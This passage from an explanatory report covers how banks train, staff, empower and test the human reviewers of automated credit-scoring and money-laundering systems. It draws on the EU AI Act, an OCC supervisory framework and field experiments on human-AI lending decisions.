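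None of these experiments tested bank reviewers. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of the research, reports that there is still little research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces. A bank can learn something about how well its own course works by training half the staff a month before the rest and giving everyone the same test in between.

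### Certifying and retesting reviewers

Before new reviewers work on live cases, the bank should test them on old ones, because attending a course does not show that someone can review a decision. The test should include enough cases in which the software was wrong. If it was wrong in only 5 of 100 test cases, a candidate who always agreed with it would score 95%.

A fairer test might use 60 old cases, with the software right in 30 and wrong in the other 30. Candidates would pass if they decided at least 24 in each group correctly. Someone who always agreed with the software, or always disagreed, would fail one of the groups. At 15 minutes a case, the test takes 15 hours, but a much shorter one would be unreliable. The table shows two candidates' chances of passing the group where the software is wrong.

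| Cases in which the software is wrong | Pass mark | Candidate who normally notices 70% of errors | Candidate who normally notices 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 93% |
| 30 | 24 | 16% | 97% |

With 10 such cases, more than a third of the weaker candidates would pass by luck.

The bank also needs to know the right answers. This is fairly easy in credit, where a corrected file shows whether a debt was real. In money-laundering cases, the bank rarely learns the truth, so the best available standard may be a conclusion that two senior investigators reached separately, without a time limit.

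Candidates should also be able to explain the model in their own words. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking which inputs matter most, how changing certain inputs affects the output, and which groups the algorithm may flag more often. An underwriter who can't answer these questions will struggle to explain a refusal to an applicant.

A yearly retest with new cases seems reasonable, plus an extra one when the bank replaces its model or a reviewer returns from a long absence. Reviewers who fail should work under supervision until they pass. The test only measures whether reviewers can find errors when they expect many of them, so banks also plant test cases in the normal queue to check whether reviewers still look for errors after a long run of harmless alerts.

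### How many reviewers a bank needs

If a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month and each takes an analyst 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 2,500 hours. An analyst may have about 130 hours a month for alerts after holidays, illness, meetings and training, so the bank needs about 19 analysts. If it employs 10, they have 1,300 hours, or 7.8 minutes for each alert.

| Arrangement | Alerts to read | Analysts | Minutes per alert |
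|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything | 10,000 | 19 | 14.8 |
| Analysts read everything | 10,000 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Software closes 4,000, analysts check 400 of them | 6,400 | 12 | 14.6 |
| Software closes 4,000, analysts check 400 of them | 6,400 | 10 | 12.2 |

The lack of time does the most harm in difficult cases, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that 9,000 of the alerts take 10 minutes each and the other 1,000 take an hour each, which again makes 2,500 hours. If the 10 analysts give every difficult alert its full hour, they have two minutes left for each of the others. If they spend the same time on every alert, they will have less than eight minutes for a case like Marek's and will probably miss the eleven small payments.

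Reviewers could also insist on 15 minutes for each alert. They would then read 5,200 a month and leave 4,800 unread, so the backlog would reach 14,400 after three months. A manager can see a backlog and ask for more staff. Hurried reviews are harder to notice because every alert still gets a decision. A bank that is short of people should therefore prefer the backlog, at least briefly, and deal with the riskiest alerts first.

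Nineteen is also a minimum. If alerts rise by a fifth for a month, the bank needs 23 people. The 15 minutes cover only the first analysis. If analysts escalate 4% of alerts and each escalated case takes a senior investigator three hours, the bank needs another nine people.

Reviews of credit refusals need fewer staff. The 300 requests a month in the earlier example take 200 hours of work, or about one and a half people. With a team that small, one illness can stop most of the reviews, so the bank should train a few underwriters as substitutes.

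### Targets, pay and job cuts

Hiring more reviewers does not help if the bank rewards them for speed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that daily targets can leave reviewers with too little time, or lead them to rush. Suppose an analyst has to finish 32 alerts a day. Closing an alert takes 10 minutes, while escalating one takes 40 because she has to build a case. If five alerts deserve escalation, closing them instead saves her two and a half hours. If the software recommended closing them, she can also use that as an excuse. If the bank needs a target, it could count each escalation as four closed alerts, or measure how often a colleague reviewing the same alerts reaches the same decisions.

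Underwriters have a different reason to agree with the software. If an underwriter approves an applicant the model refused and the borrower defaults, everyone can see whose decision it was. If she confirms a wrongful refusal, the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid. An underwriter who is blamed only for visible mistakes therefore learns to confirm refusals. The Dutch authority advises that reviewers should not fear punishment for disagreeing with an algorithm, though the organisation should still check the quality of their work. For an underwriter, this means the bank should judge her approvals by what she knew at the time.

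Managers can also influence decisions more directly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. In a bank, a manager might hint that a profitable customer's alerts should be closed quickly. The authority would keep such commercial interests out of reviewers' training entirely.

The law gives reviewers some protection. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to have a pay policy that lets them follow its conduct rules, according to CMS's *Adoption of a new directive modernising credit for consumers*. Under Article 11 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, a bank must protect its compliance officer from retaliation and ensure that commercial interests do not unduly influence her decisions. If the bank removes her, it must tell the supervisor whether the removal relates to her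 tasks under the regulation. These safeguards are written for the officer, so an analyst who escalates more alerts than her manager would like depends mainly on the officer's support, unless she reports a breach of the rules and gains whistleblower protection.

Job cuts leave less time for each case. If a bank cut its 19 analysts to 16, a reduction similar to the one Standard Chartered plans for its corporate functions, each alert would get about 12.5 minutes. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also avoid disagreeing with the software so that they don't stand out. Others might find fault with correct results because they suspect the bank will use a high rate of agreement to show that software can replace them. A bank that wants honest reviews should keep staffing decisions separate from review results and tell reviewers that it does.

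### Keeping the skill to decide alone

Reviewers who rarely decide cases without software may gradually lose the ability to do so. If software closes the simple alerts, new analysts also start with the difficult ones and never learn what ordinary payments look like. Today's senior analysts learned this from thousands of routine cases, and in ten years there may be nobody able to replace them.

The loss of skill is hard to notice while the software works. It becomes obvious when the bank has to suspend a model and its underwriters must judge a few hundred applications from payslips and credit files. It also weakens normal reviews, because a reviewer who can no longer reach an independent conclusion has nothing to compare with the software's result.

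Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly giving reviewers a decision to make without the algorithm. If the bank with 19 analysts did this for 5% of its alerts, each analyst would decide about 26 a month this way, or slightly more than one a working day. If each took 10 minutes longer than usual, the practice would add 83 hours of work a month across the team, well under one full-time job. The authority also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is suspicious.

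New analysts should spend their first weeks reviewing old alerts, including many that turned out to be harmless, with the software's ranking and recommendation hidden. They will be slower than colleagues who start with the software, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to skip this stage. The bank should therefore budget for this time in advance and not count trainees among the 19.

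## Giving staff authority to override, correct and stop

A well-trained underwriter may review 40 refused applications in one morning and find that the credit agency's data is missing the credit limit in all of them. She can approve the applicants who deserve a loan, but the software will keep refusing others while the limits are missing. Someone else has to repair the data feed, and someone has to stop the automated refusals until it is repaired.

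A bank has to assign three powers. An override changes the outcome of one case. A correction changes a rule, a threshold or a data feed, so it affects every later case. A suspension takes all or part of the system out of use.

### Who should hold each power

Reviewers should be able to override the software in the cases they handle, at least up to a certain loan amount. If an underwriter needs a manager's consent every time she disagrees, agreeing will always be quicker.

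A named manager who owns the system should be responsible for correcting it, working with its developers. A second person, whose targets do not depend on the result, should approve any change to a threshold. A manager with a backlog who raises the alert threshold will see a shorter queue within a day but may never learn about the additional launderers the system misses.

Someone with the power to suspend the system should be on duty whenever it runs, such as a risk manager, or a deputy on nights and holidays. They need to be able to act without asking anyone first. The head of lending is a poor choice because suspending the system reduces lending sales. Underwriters and analysts do not need this power, but they should know whom to call because they often see a fault first.

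Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken stop delays some applicants by a few hours, while a late one can lead to hundreds of wrongful refusals. The bank should also make clear that it will not punish a risk manager for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the bank that uses the system to appoint those people. A bank that develops its own credit model has both duties. Article 14(4), as adopted in 2024, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

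| Point | What an overseer must be able to do | Possible feature of a credit system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it to detect and address anomalies | A chart of refusals and missing data, updated through the day |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A box for the underwriter's own view, which she fills in before the score appears |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A list of the points an applicant lost for each factor |
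| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | A switch that puts all decisions on hold |

Point (d) covers overrides and point (e) covers suspension. Point (a) comes close to letting an overseer correct a rule or threshold, but none of the points expressly does, so the bank has to assign that power itself.

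If a risk manager switches off a bank's scoring model, a "safe state" would be one in which applications stay pending. Lending software that treats every application without a score as a refusal would instead refuse everyone.

Article 26(5) requires a bank to suspend use of a system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This would clearly apply to a model that began to refuse applicants of one ethnic origin. It is less clear whether it would apply to a fault that lowers everyone's score, so a bank needs its own criteria for stopping a system.

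These duties apply to credit systems from December 2027. They probably do not apply to money-laundering monitoring, but a bank buying a monitoring system would be wise to ask for the same features.

### The American framework for examiners

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 14. The closest text is the framework that the OCC published on 4 November 2026 with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

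The framework's main principle is that controls could increase with the harm a system might do. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to sort systems into tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system comes from. The table condenses the tiers that Crowell & Moring reproduce.

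| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, closing or escalating money-laundering alerts, messages that an agent sends to customers |
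| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, with mandatory human approval | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | No exposure of customer or financial data and no direct action | General questions from employees |

The examples are not mandatory, and the OCC assigns no fixed controls to the tiers. Some of the rankings are debatable. The top tier makes sense for releasing payments, because a bank may never recover a payment that it wrongly releases. The lower tier makes some sense for closing alerts, because an analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert, but the money may be gone by then too.

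Under the framework, a person in the loop or on the loop needs capacity as well as expertise, information and authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), large numbers of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, may undermine oversight. An employee who has to approve 1,000 credit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each.

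An AI system can also do harm while working normally in a technical sense, as the National Law Review article on the framework points out. An alarm that goes off only when the system crashes would miss such harm. The framework suggests safeguards including circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when a measure crosses a limit, and rate limits, which cap how much an agent can do in a given time. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) also mentions kill switches for agents that act incorrectly. Suppose an agent normally closes about 130 of the 333 money-laundering alerts that arrive each day, and a fault makes it try to close all of them. With a limit of 200 a day, at least 133 alerts stay open for analysts, and a circuit breaker could halt the agent as soon as it reaches the limit.

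The general guidance on models from April 2026 still covers ordinary scoring models. When the OCC issued that guidance, it withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. These older models, which banks use to refuse many applicants, therefore now have less specific guidance than AI agents.

Examiners have limited means of enforcing any of this. According to Crowell & Moring, rules in force since 2 November 2026 allow them to issue a formal finding, or "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The OCC (2026) also wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. A bank is therefore unlikely to receive a formal finding just because nobody has the authority to stop an automated system. But if a fault causes the bank to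 send applicants false reasons for a refusal, it may have violated Regulation B, which is binding.

Examiners were asking about shutdowns before the framework existed. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine bank examination*, cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination. They ask whether a bank has a kill switch, which people or roles may step in when a system fails, and whether it has documented backup plans. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not prescribed specific practices. As AI agents run for longer, banks will find it harder to name who may step in. JPMorgan Chase planned to introduce agents in 2026 that can run for hours without human intervention, and the person who may stop such an agent has to be reachable throughout.

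### Stopping a credit system

In a hypothetical case, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day and normally refuses 30% of them. On Monday morning the credit agency renames a field in its data feed, and credit limits stop arriving. As in the FDIC's example, the missing limits lower many applicants' scores, and the refusal rate rises to 42%. Nobody notices until Wednesday evening. By then, the bank has refused 1,260 people, about 360 more than usual.

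The bank could have noticed the fault within hours. If it counts refusals after every 200 applications, it will normally find about 60. An alarm set to go off at 80 refusals would be triggered by chance about three times a year. During the fault, it would have about a 75% chance of going off after the first 200 applications and a 93% chance of going off within the first 400. These figures assume that applicants are similar from day to day. An advertising campaign that attracts riskier borrowers would cause more false alarms.

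The overall refusal rate can also miss faults that affect few applicants. If a fault refuses everyone in a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the overall rate rises only from 30% to 33.5%, usually too little to trigger the alarm. The bank should therefore track refusal rates separately for different groups of applicants. It should also track missing data. In this case, the share of applications without a credit limit would suddenly jump, revealing the fault within minutes.

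The table shows how the same fault might unfold at a bank with a plan, assuming applications arrive evenly between 8:00 and 18:00.

| Time | Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Trigger | Monitoring software | An alarm goes off after 84 refusals among 200 applications |
| 10:15 | Stop | Risk manager on duty, or her deputy | She puts all decisions on hold |
| 10:30 | Notice | Risk manager | She informs lending staff, customer service and the credit agency; waiting applicants get a message about the delay |
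| 11:00 | Fallback | Head of underwriting | Underwriters take the urgent applications, and the rest wait |
| 15:00 | Repair | System owner and developers | They restore the missing field and rerun last week's applications to check that the results match |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Restart | A senior risk officer who did not work on the repair | She approves the restart, and underwriters check the first 50 refusals |
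| From Tuesday | Redecision | A small team of underwriters | They find the applicants whom the fault affected |

By 10:15 on Monday, the fault has caused about 27 extra refusals instead of 360. The risk manager stops approvals as well as refusals because she does not yet know the cause. Once the developers find that the missing limits can only lower scores, she can let approvals resume, since anyone who passes with a lowered score would also have passed with the correct one.

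The bank should rehearse its plan for stopping the system, because a rehearsal may show, for example, that a deputy lacks the password needed to suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, banks may document and test how they would detect a failure, suspend the system, continue the work and recover.

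### Fallbacks for lending and for monitoring

A bank has no general duty to decide loans by software, so underwriters can take over while the credit system is off, but most banks will not have enough of them. If each application takes 20 minutes, 1,000 applications a day take 333 hours, or about 48 underwriters working seven hours each. If the software can safely keep approving applicants and would refuse 420 of the 1,000, reviewing those 420 still takes 20 underwriters. For most of these people, waiting a day for the repair is better than a hurried manual decision. Underwriters can concentrate on those who cannot wait, such as a buyer who will lose a deposit tomorrow.

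Transaction monitoring is different because the law requires banks to keep doing it even while a system is under repair. If a bank switched the system off without a replacement, customers would continue to make payments, leaving a monitoring gap like the one at Metro Bank. The bank therefore needs another way to monitor transactions before it stops the main system.

The easiest fallback is the previous version of the system, if the bank has kept it and the fault is in the new version. Otherwise the bank can run a few simple rules, have analysts review the accounts of high-risk customers directly, and keep a record of all payments so the repaired system can check them later. Later checks can still lead to a suspicious activity report, but they cannot stop money that has already left.

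Simple rules produce more false alerts. If they triple the usual 333 alerts a day for three days, analysts get about 2,000 extra alerts. At 15 minutes each, these take 500 hours, nearly four analysts' work for a month. The bank should plan for these hours, or someone will be tempted to close the extra alerts in bulk.

An agent that closes alerts is much easier to stop than the system that raises them. When the agent stops, the alerts stay in the queue, where analysts can see how many are waiting. Three days without the agent would leave about 400 more alerts open, or 100 hours of work. Staff should not hesitate to suspend the agent, because letting alerts build up is a safe fallback.

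If a bank stops its automated fraud blocking, a temporary cap on payments to new recipients may be the least harmful fallback. It lets most regular payments through and limits what a thief can take. With no blocking at all, thieves can empty accounts, and if the bank blocks every payment, customers cannot pay their rent.

### Finding and redeciding the affected cases

The bank in the example refused about 360 people too many, but it does not know which ones, so it has to rerun all 1,260 refused applications with the correct credit limits. The figure of 360 is an estimate, because refusals vary by chance. The normal number of refusals in 3,000 applications could easily be 850 or 950 instead of 900.

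Rerunning only the refusals is enough here because the fault could only lower scores. Many faults raise some scores and lower others. If such a fault wrongly refused 400 people and wrongly approved 40, the bank would also see 360 extra refusals, and it would find the 40 wrong approvals only by rerunning all 3,000 applications.

The rerun should use each credit file as it stood on the day of the application. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused may have applied to several other lenders since then, and recent requests for credit can lower a score. If the rerun used today's file, the bank could refuse her because of what she did after its mistake. The affordability check should use current information, however, because if she has since borrowed the money elsewhere, she may be unable to repay two loans.

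According to the Legal 500 article on hallucinated fees, the framework suggests responding to an AI "misfire" by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person, and independently verifying that the work is complete. The bank should therefore not wait for complaints, because most of the 360 applicants will probably never ask for a review.

Harm varies widely from person to person. Someone who has not borrowed elsewhere may only need the loan and an apology. Another applicant may have borrowed €12,000 from another lender over four years at 11% when the bank would have charged 7%. She will pay about €23 more a month, or almost €1,100 in total. The bank could offer to replace the loan at its own rate and cover any early repayment fee.

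About 900 applicants will fail again with the correct data, and the bank may owe some of them a letter too. If their refusal notices gave heavy use of available credit as a main reason, that reason may have been false. Unless the bank tells them the correct reason, they may spend months paying down a card balance that didn't cause the refusal.

Similarly, if a monitoring agent has wrongly closed alerts for two weeks, the bank should reopen every alert the agent closed in that period, starting with those for high-risk customers.

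### Systems that suppliers run

Many banks rent their scoring or monitoring software, so another company may control the stop switch. The bank is still responsible for the outcome. According to Greenberg Traurig, this responsibility extends to AI from "fourth parties", such as a developer whose model is used in the supplier's product but who has no contract with the bank.

The bank needs a contractual right to suspend a supplier's service immediately, because a right to terminate with three months' notice doesn't help when decisions must stop at once. Preferably, it should also have a switch on its own side, for instance in the software that sends decisions to customers, so that it can hold all decisions even if it can't reach the supplier.

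According to National Law Review's article, the OCC encourages banks to consider other terms, including advance notice of important changes, a clear view of what the supplier's agents do, rights to monitor, test and restrict the system, and a rule on who is responsible for errors. Advance notice would have prevented the fault in the example, because the bank could have prepared for the renamed field.

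Redecision also requires the supplier to keep old model versions and the data behind each decision for an agreed period, which is easy to forget when signing a contract. If the supplier replaces the model and deletes the old version, the bank can no longer tell whether an applicant's new score reflects the correct credit limit or the new model.

For AI agents, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) recommends writing a "delegation of authority" into the supplier's contract, with limits that the bank can test and a precise point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. For example, an agent might be allowed to close alerts about low-risk customers if the payments total less than €5,000, but be required to pass on all other alerts. The supplier should report any action outside these limits, even a harmless one. Widening the agent's permissions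 would require a formal change procedure. These are the law firm's suggestions, not OCC requirements.

A large bank can probably negotiate most of these terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act strengthens the small bank's position by requiring contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions to include audit rights and exit arrangements. A small bank outside the EU can refuse to let a supplier's system make the final decision if the supplier will not allow the bank to suspend the system.

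### Keeping overrides fair

Underwriters who have the power to override can also use it unfairly, by approving a friend or refusing someone whose accent they dislike. Even honest underwriters will sometimes decide identical files differently, whereas a cut-off gives the same result for the same score. These are good reasons to control overrides, but if they were banned, nobody could help an applicant whose new job isn't factored into the model.

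Many apparent overrides are really data corrections. After the bank corrected the entry for Ana's debt, for example, her score passed the normal cut-off without an exception. If the bank records corrected data separately, far fewer decisions depend on an underwriter's judgement.

For the remaining overrides, the bank can require a reason code from a short list, such as "new employment contract" or "temporary loss of income, now over", together with a document that proves it. "Known to the branch" should not be on the list. Reason codes can also show when a rule needs correcting. If 30 of 50 overrides in a month cite new employment contracts, the bank should take such contracts into account for every applicant. This makes decisions more consistent, because applicants no longer depend on finding a sympathetic underwriter.

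A second approval makes favouritism harder if software picks the second underwriter at random. If underwriters override 40 refusals a month and each check takes 10 minutes, the checks take less than seven hours a month. But if only overrides need a second approval, underwriters have a reason to agree with the software, as the Polish employment advisers did. The bank could require a second approval only for larger loans, and also send a random sample of confirmed refusals to a second underwriter.

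Sampling confirmed refusals also helps a bank detect favouritism, which can affect who never gets an exception as well as who does. Suppose underwriters approve 30 of 200 applicants just below the cut-off in one district, but only 15 of 200 in another. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. That does not prove discrimination, but the bank should open the files and compare them. It needs a separate test of whether the overrides were right.

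Banks should apply the strictest control when an underwriter refuses an applicant whom the software would have approved. The refusal looks like any other to the applicant, so prejudice can easily stay hidden. A second underwriter should check every such refusal before the bank sends it. In transaction monitoring, staff who favour a customer usually do so by closing an alert. Relationship managers should therefore not be able to close alerts about their own clients. If the software recommends escalating an alert about a high-risk customer, a second analyst should agree before anyone closes it.

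## Testing whether human review works

Even when a bank trains its underwriters, gives them enough time and lets them override the software, their decisions can be worse than the software's alone. To find out whether review helps, the bank has to compare the decisions before and after review and know which were right. Researchers have done this in several lending experiments, and a bank can do a simpler version with its own cases.

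### Experiments with people who lend

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced software that could replace its underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares the results for about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more.

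Incentives explain some of the difference. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were keen to win business from the dealers, and they approved many risky loans just below that limit. Among loans in this range, the software's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

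In the version published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues add that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on complicated ones. This is a concern for banks that automate the easy cases and send the difficult ones to an underwriter. However, the underwriters in this experiment made decisions in place of the software and did not review its output. The experiment also measured only loans that the lender made, so it cannot show whether people or software wrongly refused more applicants.

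Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can adjust a model's result. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. In December 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers received a slider to raise or lower the credit line the model recommended. Over the next two months, these suppliers had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others.

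Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For other customers, the suppliers with the slider did no better than the rest. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made late payments worse but also brought in more orders. Two months is too short to show large losses, and lending to businesses differs from lending to consumers.

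The two experiments seem to conflict, because people did worse on difficult cases in one and better in the other. The most likely explanation is that the people had different information. A supplier may know that a customer has just won a big order, while an underwriter with a complicated car-loan file mostly has more figures to combine, which software does well. A bank should therefore send a case to a reviewer when the reviewer can get information the model doesn't have, such as Ana's proof that she had repaid her debt.

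*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw an explanation of the algorithm's assessments. The joint decisions were better than those made by either alone.

Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already very accurate. The gains came from a small number of corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons were inconsistent, for example if it refused an applicant but listed mostly favourable facts. Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made them better at choosing which decisions to override. They turned away fewer good applicants,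 without a significant rise in risky approvals.

*1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang's field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, also found that evaluators decided better, and with less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The two papers share two researchers, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

Slides for a talk, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, describe a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on people until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions based on the AI's recommendations. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the officers added more profit when a decision involved more "soft information", such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when they were tired, disliked the algorithm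 or had bad incentives. Nobody assigned these loans at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

Khoei (2026) hypothesizes in *When Models Fail* that underwriters protect a lender when an unexpected shock makes its model unreliable. If she is right, a bank that tests its reviewers only in calm times will underestimate their value.

### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

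The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people stop a biased system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, and the same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in detail.

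The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play a game that imitates borrowing. Each player borrowed 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount. On average they repaid 108. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would repay. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" model did not.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these players and chose whom to lend to. Some decided alone, some with the fair model's advice and some with the generic model's. Their earnings depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. Another 706 professionals, from human resources, made similar hiring choices.

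Without a model, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against both women and Italians. The researchers had told them that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one.

However, even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They rejected it often enough to lose its benefits but still followed it often enough to pass on its bias. A manager who looked only at how often they disagreed with the software would have concluded that they were exercising independent judgment.

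The experiment was quite unlike a bank's daily work. Participants could not open a credit file or phone an applicant, and the "loans" were worth a few euros. The software was a simple statistical model that displayed its grades, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers who read a case summary written by a language model. The results also concern lending and hiring decisions, which differ from an analyst's task of investigating an alert.

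The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, and wanted guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of joint decisions, have reviewers justify their overrides, and show reviewers data on their performance.

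### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. An op-ed he co-wrote extends the criticism to companies (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, 2021).

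A credit model might wrongly refuse many people from one district. A bank's board that would reject this model if it ran alone might accept it because underwriters will check the refusals. If the underwriters catch a quarter of the errors, three quarters of the harm remains. The bank also has less reason to fix the model, because it can blame an underwriter for each mistake.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and then get the public's approval. Banks don't need public approval for their software, but a bank could present the same evidence to its supervisor or an independent auditor before it starts using a model.

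Others have more confidence in reviewers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people improved on a very accurate algorithm, which also counts against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms well. Workload, which a bank can change, may explain some of the failures. Green himself told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), the policy school where he works.

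None of this addresses Green's point about legitimacy, because even useful reviewers can make a bad system look acceptable. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, notes that legal scholars have overlooked how human involvement is supposed to make decisions fairer. This fits Green's complaint that policymakers have assumed human review helps.

His argument is weaker when review serves as a remedy for one person. Even an excellent model would have refused Ana, because the error was in the credit agency's file, and she needed someone who could read her letter. Banks should keep customers' right to human review but not use it to justify a poor model. If a bank tells its board that underwriters will catch a model's errors, it should be able to say how many they catch.

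### Why an override rate means little alone

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 decisions, 50 of which the software got wrong. They override 20, an override rate of 2%. Twelve of the overrides correct an error and eight make a correct decision wrong, so errors fall only from 50 to 46. The table compares this team with two others that have the same override rate.

| Team | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors before review | Errors after review |
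|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 50 | 46 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 14 | 50 | 58 |

A sudden change in the rate, such as a drop from 2% to 0.2% in a month, is still worth investigating.

Some errors also cost the bank more than others. Suppose all of team B's overrides approve applicants whom the software refused. If each of the 12 right approvals earns the bank €400 and each of the eight wrong ones loses €3,000, the overrides leave the bank €19,200 worse off, even though they reduce the number of errors. The bank should also take into account that the 12 applicants are better off. To see what effect its reviewers have, it has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

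A bank can judge the approvals its underwriters make against the software's decision by whether the borrowers eventually repay. Suppose underwriters approve 480 applicants in a year whom the software had refused, and 36 of them (7.5%) default. If borrowers who scored exactly at the cut-off default at about the same rate, the underwriters chose well. If 96 of the 480 (20%) default, the underwriters approve too readily. A single default doesn't show that an approval was a mistake, because some carefully chosen borrowers will always default. When an underwriter refuses someone the software would have approved, there are no repayments to look at, so the bank needs another method.

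### Planting cases with known answers

To learn how many errors its reviewers catch, a bank needs cases whose right answer it already knows. It can take old cases in which the software was wrong, change the names and mix them into the normal queue. This is safer than showing reviewers a false score for a real applicant, which could harm that applicant. Reviewers should know that the bank does this, but not which cases are planted. Someone outside the review team has to remove each planted case before it leads to a letter, a credit search or a suspicious activity report.

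Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 55% to 82%, so the team could be mediocre or rather good. If it catches 40 of 50 next quarter, chance could easily explain the improvement.

| Planted errors | Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
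| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The bank should also include cases in which the software was right, as in the test for new reviewers. Let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of right decisions that they override. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*).

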